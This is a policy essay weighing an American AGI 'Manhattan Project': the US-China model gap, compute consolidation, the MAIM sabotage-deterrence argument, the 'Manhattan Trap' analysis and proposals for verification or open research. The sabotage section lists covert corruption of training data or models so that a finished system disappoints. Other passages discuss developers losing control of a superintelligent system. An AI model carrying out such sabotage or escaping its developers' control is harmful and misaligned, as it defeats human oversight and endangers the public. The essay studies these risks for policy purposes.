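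*How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average gap of seven months.

A gap in one skill can close quickly. In July, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American study of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. Three months later, according to The Next Web, its successor K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test on which K3 had scored 33 percent. The new model would have scored higher if its developer, Moonshot, had not removed cyberattack material from its training.

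Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, but the length of task they could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such trends often don't last, but these don't suggest that closed models are pulling away.

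Across these measurements, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly three to nine months, with shorter gaps on public tests. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the American lead could be longer than comparisons of released models show, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

### What consolidation would add

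Berg and Ho thought that pooling American compute would be equivalent to about a year of growth in training runs. If that added a full year to the American lead over China, a lead of three to nine months would become 15 to 21 months. A rough comparison with the Chinese developer Z.ai suggested a gain of only about three months, which would make the lead six to 12 months.

Both calculations assume that China does not change course. Its computing power is also divided among several companies, and its government could pool it too. If the largest Chinese developer has about the same share of its country's compute as the largest American one, pooling would multiply the size of China's largest training run by about the same factor. The United States would still have more chips in total, but the extra lead from consolidation would mostly disappear. A Chinese project would also have problems with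 duplicated work and unhappy researchers, though the Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles to taking over a company.

The American project would also lose time during setup. If moving staff, networks and data centers into one organization delayed research by six months, that delay alone would be twice the smaller estimate of the gain.

Foreign companies could benefit if a classified project took American models off the market. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth out of 215 models in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped selling their best models, many of their customers would probably choose between an older American model and the newest Chinese one. Moonshot could then spend the extra revenue on chips and research. Continuing to sell models one generation old would limit this, but with a gap of three months between American and Chinese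 models, a six-month-old American model might already be worse than its Chinese competitor.

### The sabotage argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would act before the race to superintelligence was decided. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that superintelligence could cancel out other countries' nuclear weapons, for example by locating the submarines that carry them. Rivals would have good reason to stop a country from building such a system, because that country would threaten their survival if it controlled the system and everyone's if it lost control.

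They would also have several ways to do it, which the paper arranges from mild to severe:

1. Spies read a lab's internal messages or break into its scientists' phones.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data center or its power plant.
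5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Covert sabotage is especially attractive because training runs often fail on their own, so the victim might never be sure that anyone had interfered. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that protecting a data center by building it underground would make construction take three to five times as long and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The site would still be vulnerable to a disloyal employee. They conclude that governments will hold back from such a project once they understand these obstacles. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

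*Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation for a Manhattan Project for AGI, describing it as a desert compound of top researchers seeking a monopoly on power. That description fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan much better. To stop the Commission's version, a rival would have to attack commercial data centers all over the United States.

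The historical cases only partly support the argument. Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that made heavy water for Germany's atomic research in February 1943, but the plant was producing again within months. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching. The paper's examples of preventive attack were never carried out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested striking the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Both countries went on to build large arsenals.

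*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence would slow AI progress but could not stop it permanently. However, a delay might be enough for a rival to catch up. If the project were only six months ahead, a rival could erase its lead by setting it back six months.

A rival trying to stop a training run would have trouble choosing a target. Satellites can spot a giant data center, but a training run like those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models uses only a small part of a modern lab's chips, and outsiders can't see which part. A spy inside the lab could find out, which makes espionage and covert sabotage much more practical than missile strikes.

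Several companies already say they want to build superintelligence, and there is no public record of a government sabotaging one of their training runs. Perhaps Chinese leaders don't believe superintelligence is close, or perhaps several competing companies worry them less than a single project under the president would. Sabotage may also have happened without anyone noticing. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against the claim that MAIM is already the default, but it is weak evidence of how China would react to a US government project named after the Manhattan Project.

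According to *Against racing to AGI*, better security could create a dangerously unstable standoff, because if projects became very hard to sabotage quietly, a rival could threaten them only with a ballistic missile attack. Meeting RAND's strictest security level would bring a project closer to that point. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. They also propose having an AI system inspect facilities and report only whether they are following the rules.

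### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that the assumptions behind the case for racing undermine it. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. The case needs both assumptions, because without a decisive advantage coming second would be tolerable, and if China didn't understand the stakes, it wouldn't be racing.

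They derive three dangers from those assumptions. China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The developers might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat the world's armies, which would be a catastrophe. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their own country.

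China could keep up with the project by stealing its research, but secrecy that prevented this would give China more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war: China doesn't realize how important superintelligence is, the project stays hidden, or China thinks it has a good chance of winning the race. The first contradicts the reason for racing, and a huge project is hard to hide. In the third case, the race would be so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

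This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner's version, because he accepts both assumptions, but it is weaker against someone who wants a project as insurance. Kuiken supported the Commission's proposal because China might surprise the United States, which is a good reason to prepare even if AGI turns out to give no decisive advantage.

Real governments are also less certain than the ones in the model. Chinese leaders who gave an American project a 10 percent chance of success might well prefer to wait, because bombing data centers in a nuclear-armed country is extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might expect a limited attack not to escalate. They cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader, though the players faced no real consequences.

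The argument about losing control of AI is harder to rebut. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too fast for anyone else to respond, which would leave developers very little time to test their safety methods. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of losing control above 10 percent if the alternative was losing the race.

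### Whether both sides would rather stop

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back as long as it believed the other would too. They illustrate this with made-up scores:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

Suppose American leaders think the chance that China will hold back is *p*. For the United States, holding back then has an expected value of 10*p*, and racing has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or only about 11 percent.

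That result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent confident. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, say 12, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about how good victory would be. Katzke and Futerman rate it low because they think the winner would probably face a war, an uncontrollable system or the end of its democracy.

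They also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, an outcome it considers equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. If an agreement cut China's chance to 5 percent, that government would stop.

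The response of rivals would then depend on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Current practice suggests otherwise, since labs use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and train new models, and the runs that matter may be a small share of the total. An inspector who could only count chips and measure electricity would miss a lot, so verification would probably require access to the software as well.

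*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armies want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. They would rely on the threat of sabotage instead. But sabotage also requires knowing what a rival is building, so better verification would help either approach.

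### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner proposes to reduce the danger of a close race by building a bigger lead, having the government protect it, and using some of the extra time for safety work. The private labs already have a lead without a state project, though they may not be able to protect it from spies.

Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China tolerated being behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm. Those are very large assumptions, and the current US lead gives them little support. A lead of six to 12 months might be plenty if superintelligence arrived during it, but nobody could know in advance whether it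 would.

A single project would be easier to slow or halt, which gives people who fear AI itself another reason to want one. If OpenAI stops training a model today, Anthropic and Google can carry on. A government with one project could stop it with one order and would have no domestic competitor. It could also offer China a single set of facilities to inspect.

The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but hardly anyone else did. A large state project acquires staff, budgets and new purposes, and the officials who could stop it are usually the ones who argued for it.

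A government also doesn't need to own a lab to restrain it, as the June 2026 export order showed. Stopping a training run would require different powers, but Congress could grant them without merging the companies. A single project would be simpler to halt, but the government would then be the organization that didn't want to halt it. Katzke and Futerman note that extreme centralization also leaves a project more vulnerable to a single military attack.

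Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, compared one Western project with several in December 2024. A single project would end the race among Western companies, but it might provoke China into racing harder. It would have fewer places to defend against spies, but would attract more determined attacks. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because several projects would limit one another and give more people access to advanced AI. They tentatively concluded that centralizing would be a mistake, though they thought a well-designed single project could be better than badly governed competitors.

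OpenAI, Anthropic and Google currently have similarly capable systems, so no chief executive has a monopoly on the best ones. This check could disappear if one company pulled far ahead, leaving a choice between a private monopoly and a public one. AI Futures' *AI 2040* warns that even if companies solve the technical safety problem, a handful of people, or just one, could control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

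### Critics of the nuclear analogy

In a state project, that person could be the president. Gibbons points out that the president can already order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. Gibbons sees a similar problem at the AI companies, where a single executive can decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. The nuclear example is a reason to doubt that moving AI into the government would by itself put it under safer control. A project could require several officials to approve important decisions, but Congress has considered such a rule for the first use of nuclear weapons and hasn't adopted it.

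The historian Adam Tooze raised a different objection in an October 2026 Financial Times column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic. He argues that the Manhattan Project was a model of government industrial policy and began an age of state-funded big science, whereas private companies developed AI from the technology and business of search engines and advertising. Rich technology firms funded AI at first, and it now depends increasingly on Wall Street. Tooze also notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilization, and that the kind of danger people now discuss in Silicon Valley came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

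A government might be able to take over AI development that began in private companies, but investors' reactions could limit the resources it would command. Investors who expected Washington to absorb the leading labs would have less reason to buy their shares or lend them money for data centers. A long public debate about consolidation could therefore shrink the private investment that the project was supposed to pool. Generous compensation would prevent some of that decline.

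### Keeping options open

RAND published a national strategy in 2026 that describes seven possible strategies, from free-market acceleration to a global halt (summarized in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). It recommends that the United States spend money now so that it can still choose among them later, rather than commit to racing or restraint. The government would build tools for verifying agreements, learn more about who has computing power, and prepare plans for emergencies.

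An AGI Manhattan Project is closest to the strategy RAND calls "dominance", in which the United States leads AI development and suppresses other countries' programs. According to Clark's summary, this may be sensible if the United States can gain a decisive advantage and keep it. RAND treats both conditions as unknown. The short gap with China is evidence against a lasting advantage at today's level of capability, but not necessarily if AI began to improve itself much faster.

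Staying flexible has a drawback, because some options expire. Even the wartime Manhattan Project was slow to start, and a government that waited for proof that it needed an AGI project might be too late to start one. RAND's preparations would shorten the time needed to start. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the country isn't making them, and compares its approach to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

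### Making the research public

*AI 2040*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five others, recommends nearly the opposite of a classified project. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of the standoff over data centers.

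Plan A rejects both the premise that secrecy does more good than harm and the goal of leading. AI Futures does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. The measured gap of three to nine months is consistent with that expectation. It also means the United States would give up a real but fairly small advantage by publishing its research, unless its labs' unreleased models are much further ahead.

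China could gain from American openness while hiding some of its own work, especially small experiments, which are easier to hide than large data centers. Plan A relies on governments checking one another's research as well as their chips, which would be far more intrusive than most arms control agreements. Plan A recommends this approach but doesn't expect governments to carry it out. Even a detailed scenario of how the parts of a plan might fit together can't show that Washington and Beijing would agree to it.

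Aschenbrenner forecast a project that would start before the deal in Plan A. If the United States had already moved its best researchers to a secure site, Chinese leaders would have less reason to believe its offer to publish everything, and American officials would have more secrets to give up.
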